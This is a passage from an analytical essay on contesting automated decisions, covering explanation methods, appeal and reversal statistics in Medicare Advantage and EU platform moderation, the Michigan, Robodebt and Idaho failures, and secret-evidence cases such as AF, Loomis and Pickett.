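The models could disagree because all their estimates are close to the threshold, say between 0.57 and 0.62. She would then be a borderline case, and any threshold will leave somebody just below it. Or the estimates could range from 0.30 to 0.90, which would mean that the lender knows very little about people like her. The wider range seems a much better reason to have someone look at her application, although the models could split 7 to 13 in either case. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report such disagreement to the people affected. Somebody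 would still have to decide how much disagreement should reverse a refusal when most of the estimates supported it.

A cryptographic proof would not reveal any of this. The lender could prove that it had fixed its model in advance and applied the same one to every applicant. That proof would still be valid even if the nurse would have got her loan with a different random number at the start of training.

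### False data and missing evidence

False data give a more conclusive ground for reversal. If a person can prove that her true data are x and not x̃, and the lender's model would have approved x, then the refusal was epistemically wrong, provided the model is right about x. The lender could deny this only by disputing the accuracy of its own model.

The namesake's missed payments fit this exactly, but the applicant cannot run the secret model to show that her true data would get her the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what if" access, which would let people choose a limited set of inputs and see what the model returns for them. She could remove the two missed payments and see whether the result rose above 0.60.

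The remaining kind of evidence concerns facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can show the professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and the professor will take them into account. Similarly, if the lender's model looks only at current income, the nurse might show the lender a signed contract for a better-paid job. The refusal may be the best decision on the data the model used and still be wrong once the lender knows about the contract. The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the nurse has to persuade somebody that it raises her chance of repaying enough to justify the loan. Some people whom the lender wrongly refuses will have no such evidence, such as an applicant who will repay only because she later wins the lottery.

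Freiesleben and colleagues support this proposal with a theorem that, if the probabilities are accurate, decisions based on more evidence contain no more mistakes on average than decisions based on less. As stated, the theorem is reliable only for a threshold of 0.50. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 0.60 chance of repaying, and every applicant appears to have a 0.61 chance. The lender approves them all, and 39 of every 100 decisions are mistakes. New evidence then shows that half of the applicants have a 0.55 chance and half have a 0.67 chance. The lender now refuses the people at 0.55, most of whom would have repaid, and 44 of every 100 decisions are mistakes.

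The lender is still better off with the evidence. A threshold of 0.60 implies that the lender regards a bad loan as one and a half times as costly as a good loan it failed to make, and with that weighting the evidence reduces its losses by about 11 per cent. So the principle that lenders should use all the available evidence still holds, but following it will not always reduce the number of people they wrongly refuse.

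Freiesleben and colleagues think EU law arguably entitles people to all this already, since the GDPR lets them express their point of view and "meaningful information" could include the results of "what if" questions. The Court of Justice did not go that far in CK's case. Lenders could also object to the cost of training extra models and answering everyone who sends in evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it is questionable whether an organisation should automate decisions if it cannot support people who want to contest them.

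### Which counterfactual would help?

Huang and Grote reach a similarly pessimistic view by looking at the different things that can go wrong. In one of their cases, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system calculates that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or an outdated record. A counterfactual that mentions the ratio would reveal the mistake, because she can calculate that hers is already low enough. But such errors are fairly random, and nothing ensures that the explanation she receives will mention the ratio.

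The vegan man with thalassemia has a different difficulty. If the hospital tells him that it would not have rated him at high risk of fatigue if he were not vegan, he has the information he needs to object. But he will realize this only if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected and why his condition makes him an exception, which many patients would not know.

Huang and Grote also discuss Kyle Behm, a real job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. The most useful counterfactual for him is that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. He also needs to show that his disorder caused the low score and was irrelevant to the job. He had reports from earlier jobs showing that it had not affected his work. Another candidate with the same score and explanation but no such reports might have no case.

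A decision usually has many true counterfactuals. Suppose Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change that would alter the decision may report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it involves a larger change, because race should not have affected the decision.

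To rule out discrimination, someone would also have to test changes to combinations of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Two characteristics with two possible values each require three tests. In general, n such characteristics require 2ⁿ − 1 tests, so ten require 1,023.

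Huang and Grote regard this growth as a serious drawback. For a conventional scoring model, the growth seems manageable, because a computer can run 1,023 variations almost instantly and report only those that change the decision. Choosing which characteristics to vary is harder. As with the proof about reversing an applicant's gender, a model that discriminates only through other data, such as postcodes in a segregated city, will pass every test.

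### Who chooses the explanation?

The organisation that made the decision usually chooses the explanation, and Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this gives it an interest in choosing a harmless one. The lender in the namesake's case could tell the applicant only that a higher income would have changed the decision. This would be true, but it would give her nothing to dispute and might even encourage her to work longer hours.

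Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". According to Huang and Grote, they propose requiring the explanation that best helps the person understand why the organisation decided as it did. American law similarly requires lenders to state their principal reasons. Huang and Grote object that someone's race might have made the difference to a rejection without being the main reason for it, and that this should be enough for her to contest it.

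Explanations may also discourage people from objecting. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about new research, reports that explaining how AI reaches decisions can increase trust in unfavourable rulings and make people less inclined to appeal. This is welcome if the rulings are right, but it would equally benefit an organisation that made a mistake.

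### A limited number of "what if" questions

Huang and Grote would let the person choose the counterfactuals. She could query the model a limited number of times, changing her data each time to see whether the decision would have been different. Behm could have checked the effect of his personality test and then of anything else he suspected, and the employer could not have answered only that he would have got the job with a doctorate. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same "what if" access, although they are more interested in correcting false data.

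The number of answers has to be limited because someone with enough of them could reconstruct the model, as people could by pooling their scores, and might also learn something about the people whose data trained it. A lender could reduce the risk by answering only "approve" or "refuse". That would still be enough for the applicant with the false entries, who only needs to know whether she would have got the loan without them.

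Other people may not know what to ask. They can start with the explanation they find most plausible, or spread their questions across different kinds of data. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a short document listing the features the model relies on most. They also take up Vredenburgh's proposal of case workers, who would know the law and the model, remember earlier disputes, and help people choose their questions. A case worker who knew about Behm's disorder might have thought of the personality test when he did not.

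Case workers are expensive, and better knowledge of the model makes it easier to game, which tends to favour people who are already well off. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense and gaming to tolerate, and offer their proposal as one example of the support people need. The proposal also depends on the lender's honesty, since a person who questions a secret model cannot tell whether the answer came from the model used to refuse her.

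### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes the more basic objection that technical explanations describe how a system reached a decision rather than the reasons that support it. Philosophers of science distinguish between the two. A judge's mood may have influenced a ruling, but the judgment has to give facts, law and an argument, not a description of the judge's mood or neural activity. Górski thinks that methods such as LIME give refused borrowers something closer to a description of neural activity than to a judgment.

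On this view, a bank that tells a customer the weights in its model may comply with the law on paper without helping her, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". A justification would set out the facts of her case and the legal and contractual rules that apply, and connect them in an argument she and a supervisor could follow. Górski argues that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already requires this if courts read it broadly, because the explanation must cover the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. A bank that buys its scores from an agency would have to do more than cite the score, just as a Polish judge relying on an expert must do more than report that the expert gave an opinion.

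Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works. Some evidence suggests that current methods do not supply a rationale. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested methods that pick out the passages behind a model's predictions about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. A legal expert judged whether the passages supported a finding that a state had violated someone's rights, and whether they were sufficient for it. One method's passages failed both tests in nine documents out of ten, and another's in seven out of ten. Many were fragments, such as stray dates or nouns without verbs. This was one expert's view of a few documents, but anyone would find it hard to contest a decision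 using such fragments.

Explainability researchers have paid little attention to what explanations are for. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. *Position* (2026) reports that, of 617 explainability papers surveyed from leading machine-learning conferences, 77 per cent proposed a new method and only 11 per cent formally defined any goal for an explanation.

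A justification would help the applicant with the false entries. The lender might write that she missed two payments on a certain account, that its policy is to refuse people with two recent missed payments, and that no exception applies to her. She could answer that the account is not hers. But the lender in this example uses a model that weighs many factors together and has no such policy. Somebody might have written the argument about missed payments afterwards to defend the result.

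Górski does not fully resolve this problem. He suggests that language models could draft justifications from case details and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to reduce errors. He acknowledges that such models may produce convincing falsehoods. A persuasive argument unrelated to how the decision model produced the refusal would fail both the test in *Chenery*, under which only the reasons an agency relied on count, and the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied". It could also mislead the applicant more than a list of weights would.

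### Does an explanation have to win the case?

Defenders of explanations can reply that this standard is too demanding. An explanation needs only to trigger a review, and the reviewer can then look for evidence that would overturn the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by this lower standard. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should lead to a reversal, but accept that an error close to someone's case may be a starting point for a challenge. A court may likewise hear an appeal on grounds that would not be enough to win it.

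The reply is strong when an explanation directs someone to a fact she can check. "Recent missed payments" does not prove that the refusal was wrong, but it directs the applicant to her credit report and bank statements, which can. *Enabling contestation* (2026), a dissertation on AI in the courts, makes the related point that litigants may be unable to challenge important evidence if nobody explains the system behind it. The proofs about counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors also do not cover a plain list of reasons that names an entry on someone's file.

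The applicant's case is weaker when the explanation is merely odd. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make mistakes somewhere, so if any nearby error were enough for a review, a lender might have to review nearly every refusal. The applicants at 0.20 and 0.80 would both get a review, and the reviewer would need information from outside the model to tell them apart. If the reviewer only ran the model again, both would receive 0.40 and another refusal.

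An explanation might not lead the nurse to ask for a review. Her data are correct, the reasons in her notice are true, and a slightly higher income would have changed the result. She would have no reason to ask unless the lender told her that 7 of its 20 models would have approved the loan.

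## Do people appeal, and how have faulty systems been found out?

Like the nurse, most people who are refused never challenge the decision, at least where anyone has kept count. Some of the best records come from American health insurance. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, lets private insurers provide its benefits through Medicare Advantage. These insurers require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments, and the government collects figures on how often they refuse and how often they reverse a refusal.

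### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 per cent, in whole or in part in 2024, the latest year with figures for both appeals and reversals. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

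KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a newer but less useful reversal rate of 67 per cent for 2025. That rate covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, so the difference from 80.7 per cent may reflect which cases were counted. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals behind the rate, so an insurer that reports reversing 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

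### How many of the other refusals were wrong?

It would be a mistake to conclude that four in five refusals are wrong. Out of every 1,000 refusals in 2024, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 of those appeals succeeded. Even if every appeal reached the right result, very different error rates could produce these numbers:

| | If 150 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong | If 800 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong |
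|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appealed | 93 of 150 (62%) | 93 of 800 (12%) |
| Rightly refused people who appealed | 22 of 850 (3%) | 22 of 200 (11%) |

Most refusals may be right if people with good cases are much more likely to appeal, but most are wrong if people appeal more or less at random. The appeal figures alone show only that between 93 and 978 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, because nobody has checked the 885 that were not appealed.

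Either pattern is plausible. Doctors often know which refusals they can overturn and have little reason to spend time on the rest. But people with good cases may be unable to pursue them. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest government decisions, because they often cannot pay a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and the paperwork takes time away from work or caring for relatives. Someone who needs treatment may also be too ill to appeal.

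The share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, while the reversal rate stayed above 80 per cent. If the people with the best cases had already been appealing, the additional appeals should have succeeded less often. This suggests that some people with good cases still do not appeal, although the mix of treatments and insurers may also have changed.

A better method is to check a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this with 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and found in 2022 that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rate on appeal, but if 13 per cent of the refusals in 2024 were also wrong, there would be about 530,000 wrong refusals, more than the total number of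 appeals.

Reversal is also an imperfect measure of error because it may rest on new evidence, as with the disability claims in *Mathews*. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer required.

Reversal rates also depend on the reviewer's incentives. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. There is no such automatic check on Medicaid insurers, which cover people on low incomes, or on insurers selling individual policies on the federal marketplace. In 2025, Medicaid insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed refusals and marketplace insurers reversed 43 per cent. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make Medicare Advantage insurers reconsider more carefully. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that the refusals were sound or that the reviewers had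 no reason to check them carefully.

### Appeals against social media platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has created an even larger system of appeals. It lets people complain to an online platform that has removed their post, suspended their account or left up something they reported. If the platform rejects the complaint, they can take it to an independent dispute body.

By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not say what share of all moderation decisions users appealed, so there is no appeal rate to compare with the 11.5 per cent for Medicare Advantage.

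Platforms reverse their decisions on appeal at very different rates. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. Overall, the platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, but the rate was 9.6 per cent at YouTube and 93.5 per cent at the clothing retailer SHEIN. These companies make different kinds of decisions, so the gap does not show that YouTube is more accurate.

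Few complaints go beyond the platform. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. The outside bodies found against the platform in 85.5 per cent of the disputes they decided, but many of those were probably cases that nobody could examine.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, is based in Dublin and may decide for the user by default if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) lists 7,378 default decisions, 1,714 in which reviewers saw the content and disagreed with the platform, and 1,193 in which they saw it and agreed. Users therefore won 88 per cent of all cases but only 59 per cent of those that a reviewer examined.

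The rate among examined cases has since risen to 74 per cent, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The report covers October 2025 to September 2026, when the body received 43,000 disputes. Platforms may have become worse at moderating, but the mix of disputes also changed. Fraud and scams became the most common subject from April 2026, and in the earlier report reviewers had disagreed with 36 of 45 decisions to leave such material up. More disputes of this kind would raise the average even if platforms made no more mistakes than before.

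People who had lost their accounts were the least likely to have their case reviewed on its merits. The Dublin body had accepted more than 5,000 of their disputes by March 2026, but platforms had sent it the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. Reviewers sided with the user in about a third of those. In the remaining cases, users could receive a decision in their favour that contained no finding about what they had posted, and many wrote to complain.

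Users who win a dispute often see no change, because the decisions do not bind the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. Content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90 per cent of cases at TikTok but about 13 per cent at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, found that the system works but listed five problem areas, including how decisions are carried out and how platforms tell users that the system exists.

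### Do appeals improve the original decisions?

Appeals could help even people who never appeal, if the prospect of being overruled makes the decision maker more careful. Fiala and Husovec tested this in a laboratory in 2018 and 2019, with a game that imitated content moderation. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that participants playing the platform decided more accurately when an outside body could overrule them.

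The result depended on who paid. In the game, a complainant paid a substantial fee, which discouraged weak complaints. If the complaint succeeded, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body, so its mistakes were expensive.

Under the DSA, by contrast, all eleven dispute bodies are free to users, and platforms pay whether they win or lose but can ignore the outcome. Sullivan and colleagues, drawing on their work for an industry group of platforms that pay for these disputes, argue that this rewards more disputes instead of better decisions. Despite that interest, they are right that a platform saves less by being accurate if it also pays for the disputes it wins. Charging users a fee would create another problem, since the people who find it hardest to appeal are often those with the least money.

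### Why might an explanation reduce appeals?

The experiment on AI-assisted court rulings, by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, looked at the person affected instead. It asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. ResponseSource gives the average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale:

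| What participants received | Average intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations lowered the average by 0.80 or 0.93 points. This can't be converted into a standardised effect size without the spread of the answers. Even the lowest average was above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants who got an explanation still leaned towards appealing. Their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60.

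Fewer appeals could be a good result, because a person who learns that the ruling rests on facts she accepts may sensibly decide that an appeal is not worth the expense. But explaining how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining the recommendation did, although participants learned nothing from it about their own cases. It might have given them grounds to think the system reliable in general, which is some reason not to appeal, but they could not have used it to notice that the court had the wrong facts.

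The researchers also found that respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust, but a court can explain a mistaken ruling as respectfully as a correct one.

Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on who drops out. Suppose an agency refuses 100 people, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. Giving them an explanation reduces appeals from 50 to 35. If the 15 people who drop out were all rightly refused, the agency saves money and nobody loses anything. If both groups drop out at the same rate, 3 of the 15 were wrongly refused and will stay refused.

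An experiment could tell these outcomes apart only if it included both correct and mistaken rulings and compared how much an explanation reduced appeals against each. Studying people with something at stake would also help. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes had affected individuals with real cases in the UK justice system.

### Three systems that failed for years

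Michigan's unemployment agency, Australia's welfare department and Idaho's Medicaid programme all used automated calculations that harmed large numbers of people.

| | Michigan fraud findings | Australia's Robodebt | Idaho disability budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | The rule: mismatched records and silence counted as fraud | The rule: average income stood in for actual income | The data behind the formula, and the formula itself |
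| How long it lasted | Nearly two years, from October 2013 | About four years, from 2015 | About five years, from 2011 to a court ruling |
| What individual challenges achieved | Relief for some people, then a group lawsuit and a mass review | Individual debts cancelled, until one case forced a concession | Disclosure of the formula, then a ruling for everyone affected |
| Would a proof that the system ran as specified have caught it? | No | No | No |

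Michigan's MiDAS software compared people's claims for unemployment benefits with what employers reported. When the records differed, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If they did not reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

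People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state started collecting. Claimants' lawyers saw the same defects in case after case. A group lawsuit in 2015 led to a settlement under which the agency reviewed its past findings. It concluded that 85 per cent of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong. Human involvement evidently helped, but the agency still judged 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part to be wrong.

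Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared people's annual income, from tax records, with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. If someone did not supply payslips, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost his job, and correctly reported no income for the next six. His annual income was A$26,000, so the calculation assigned him A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing. The government would then claim he had been overpaid.

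The law based benefits on what people had actually earned in each fortnight, so the average could not prove a debt. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled so in March 2017. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not rely on his ruling. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. In November 2019 the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid, in a case she had brought. The Federal Court later put the total claimed at A$1.73 billion or more, from about 433,000 people.

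The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the scheme's rules in 2017 but missed the fault. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The resulting report criticised how the department treated people and recommended improvements, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. A Royal Commission found in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the idea as early as 2014.

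A cryptographic proof would have provided the same reassurance as the Ombudsman, with greater certainty. It could have confirmed that the department had divided A$26,000 by 26 correctly, but the man would still have been charged money he did not owe.

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities received a yearly budget for care at home or in the community. The state introduced a formula to set the amounts, and some people's budgets fell sharply. They could see the new amount but not the reason for it, because the state said the formula was a trade secret. A group of them sued in 2012 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the court made the state disclose the formula.

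Experts could then examine how the state had built the formula. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its records because of missing or implausible entries, so the people in the remaining records did not necessarily resemble those whose budgets the formula was setting. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that the formula produced arbitrary results and that its use violated due process. The ruling applied to about 4,000 people, most of whom had never had their budgets examined by an expert.

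At any point, the state could have produced a valid zero-knowledge proof that it had applied its formula to everyone. It could also have proved what share of its records it had used, which would have alerted an expert to the problem. But someone would have had to think to ask for that number while the formula was still secret, and the state had no reason to volunteer it.

### What appeals find and audits miss

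Appeals bring in facts and arguments missing from the organisation's records. Anyone with payslips could show when they had been out of work, and Carney needed only one such case to see that the averaging rule had no legal basis. The Ombudsman had access to the whole scheme but judged its accuracy by the department's own information.

Audits can find errors in the cases of people who never complain. Many of the people Michigan accused did not know they had anything to appeal, and the fewer who knew, the better the system would have looked if judged by its number of appeals. Only the review of past findings, including uncontested ones, showed how often the agency had been wrong. Mashaw recommended similar quality control, but he wanted agencies to do it routinely, whereas Michigan did it after a lawsuit.

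Audits are also better at finding faults that no individual can see, such as the disparities in New York's hiring tools. An Idaho resident could tell that her budget was too small, but not that the state had discarded most of its data. However, experts examined the budget formula only because people affected by it went to court. The state's testing had already found unexplained differences between regions, according to Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the residents, but the state had kept using the formula.

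An organisation can also use individual settlements to protect a faulty rule. The Australian government cancelled Masterton's debt, which gave her what she wanted but delayed a judgment that would have helped everyone else. An agency that repeatedly loses or concedes the same point should publish that fact and look for similar cases. An auditor could check that it does, and compare the appeals with a random sample of uncontested decisions. With a sample of 1,000, the auditor could estimate a 20 per cent error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. A much smaller sample would have been enough to show that most of Michigan's automated accusations were false.

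## Can a decision be contested while the reasoning stays secret?

Idaho residents could show what was wrong with the formula for their budgets only after a court made the state disclose it. Other organisations have better reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an informant or stopping applicants from gaming a credit model. Some courts have therefore let someone else examine the secret material on behalf of the person affected. Computer scientists have proposed keeping the model secret and proving that the explanation of its decision is genuine. Either arrangement could help the refused loan applicant, but only if she also learns specific facts she can dispute.

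### A lawyer who cannot talk to the client

Under the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, the British Home Secretary could impose a control order, without a conviction, on anyone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The order could include a long curfew and limits on where the person went. If the evidence was secret, the court held part of the hearing without the person or their lawyers. A separate lawyer, called a special advocate, represented the person's interests in that part. The advocate saw the secret evidence but could then communicate with the person only if the court agreed.

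A special advocate could cross-examine the government's witnesses, point out contradictions or innocent interpretations, and argue that the government should disclose more, but could not present an alibi they had never heard about.

AF, a dual British and Libyan national, was under a control order. The government told him that he had links with Islamist extremists, and he showed that his links with the people it named were innocent. Everyone accepted that the evidence he had seen did not justify the order, so the case against him lay in the secret material. A judge found that his special advocates had done all they reasonably could, but that without his instructions their efforts were ineffective.

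An expert who inspected the lender's model and the loan applicant's file on her behalf, but could not talk to her, would have the same difficulty. The expert could test whether the model's estimates were accurate in general, but the two missed payments would look like any others, because only the applicant could say that the account was not hers.

### The minimum that a person must know

In February 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on this problem in *A v United Kingdom*, a case about suspected terrorists whom Britain had detained without trial. It held that a special advocate could not act usefully on a detainee's behalf unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions.

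The court gave the example of an allegation that someone had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The accused person could answer by showing that he was elsewhere, even if he never learned who had informed on him. But a hearing was unfair if he received only general assertions and the decision rested solely or decisively on secret evidence.

The House of Lords applied the same rule to control orders that June, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). Macdonald (2009) reports in *New Judgment* that all nine judges agreed. The government had given AE, another of the men who appealed, a fairly long list of allegations, but almost all of them were very general. A typical one was that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain. He could deny this but hardly disprove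 it without a place or a date.

The government had a reasonable counterargument. Lord Hoffmann had objected in an earlier case that such a rule would force the Home Secretary either to reveal material that a judge thought should stay secret or to give up an order needed to protect the public. Disclosing an allegation also seemed pointless if the secret evidence was so strong that no answer could change the outcome.

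Lord Phillips partly agreed. Reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, and he thought experienced judges could have identified the hopeless cases without much risk of injustice. But the European court had found hearings unfair even when the tribunal was certain that the secret evidence had no innocent explanation. He also thought there were good reasons for a strict rule. Suspicion can rest on a misunderstanding that only the suspect can clear up, and a judge cannot always tell when it does. People also resent decisions they had no chance to influence, and the public needs to see justice done rather than take it on trust.

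A cryptographic proof is open to a similar objection. Even if the proof is conclusive about the data on file, the person affected may know that the data are wrong.

After the ruling, the government had to either disclose more or stop relying on the secret material. A judge in one of the earlier hearings had worried that this would make control orders useless in many cases. Baroness Hale was more optimistic, observing that authorities in other countries often found they could disclose more when a court pressed them. The Home Secretary revoked AF's order that August, according to a later judgment in the same litigation, also called *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*. AF had spent almost two and a half years under the order, part of that time with a 16-hour curfew.

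The loan applicant probably could not rely on this rule in court. Lord Phillips stated it for people who face consequences at least as severe as those of a control order. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court did not require the same disclosure for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was claiming discrimination.

But the distinction between an allegation and its sources is useful for lending too. "Poor credit history" is a general assertion, like the allegation about AE's jihadi pedigree. "Missed payments in March and April on a card from Example Bank" is more like the allegation about the training camp, because the applicant can reply that she never had that card. The lender can tell her this without revealing how its model weighs missed payments.

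### Letting the other side see the secret

European companies that sue each other over stolen trade secrets get more access than AF did. Under Article 9 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, a court can limit who reads the confidential documents and attends the hearings, but it must admit at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers or other representatives. These people may not use or disclose what they learn, and this duty normally continues after the case ends.

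The lawyer and the client have therefore seen the same documents and can discuss them, unlike a special advocate and a suspect. The client may well work for a direct competitor, yet EU lawmakers evidently considered a duty of confidence sufficient protection. This weakens a lender's claim that it could never safely show a refused applicant anything.

Article 9 does not itself entitle her to see the model, because it applies only to lawsuits over the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of trade secrets. In the Austrian credit-scoring case, the Court of Justice left it to an authority or court to decide how much CK could see. A lender could also fairly say that admitting one employee of a competitor is different from showing its model to thousands of people, any of whom might publish it. This is a good reason not to send the model out with every refusal, but a weaker reason to withhold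 it from a single applicant whose case depends on it.

### A secret score at sentencing

American courts have faced similar disputes over software in criminal cases. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a program that rates an offender's risk of committing further crimes from one to ten. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited this among the reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

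Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed its factors. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that it was enough for Loomis to see the inputs and his scores, without seeing how the inputs were weighted. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which recorded 12 arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answer. He had also seen the same scores as the judge and could argue that other evidence contradicted them.

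This access would let the loan applicant find the missed payments. It is less help to someone whose data are correct but whose score is still wrong. In *Loomis*, the defendant and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. He believed the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men. The court approved the use of sex either way, because it made the scores more accurate.

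The court ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must include a warning that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as too risky.

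Loomis still lost, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

The warnings are very easy to provide, but they do not tell a judge how far to discount a particular score. The limits on using the score are more useful, because they require the judge to find reasons that the offender can see and answer. The lender in the loan example could not meet that requirement, because it refuses everyone whose estimate is 0.60 or lower and has no other reason for refusing them.

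### The DNA program in *Pickett*

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division gave a defendant much more. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask. Some DNA samples did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to both objects. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA data fit the suspect with how well they fit an unrelated person.

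The trial court held a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use as evidence, and Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code. The prosecution offered two substitutes. One was a set of 36 validation studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, had written or co-written six of those.

The other was a supervised visit, in which a defence expert could look at the code on a provided computer and take notes only by hand. The expert would automatically owe $1 million if the secrets got out, even through carelessness. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin himself estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

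The trial judge thought this was enough, but the appeal court did not. It ordered the company to give the defence the source code and development records under a protective order that would forbid any other use. The defence expert had explained that he needed to run and test the program as well as read it, and to consult specialists in other fields.

The court objected mainly that none of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out its intended method. This kind of program is also harder to test from outside. A blood test can check a breathalyser's reading, but there is no true likelihood ratio to compare with TrueAllele's answer.

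Experience with another DNA program, New York City's FST, supported the court's view. FST had been through validation studies, but independent reviewers who obtained the code found that it dropped some data from its calculation without telling the user. The court noted a suggestion that this feature was added after one of the studies. If so, a commitment to the tested version would have shown that the code had changed, but someone would still have had to read the code to find out what the change did.

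The court also cited errors in a competing program, STRmix, but these are weaker evidence because, as the court acknowledged, testing had revealed them before anyone inspected the code. STRmix's makers complained that some briefs in the case had described their software incorrectly (STRmix, 2021).

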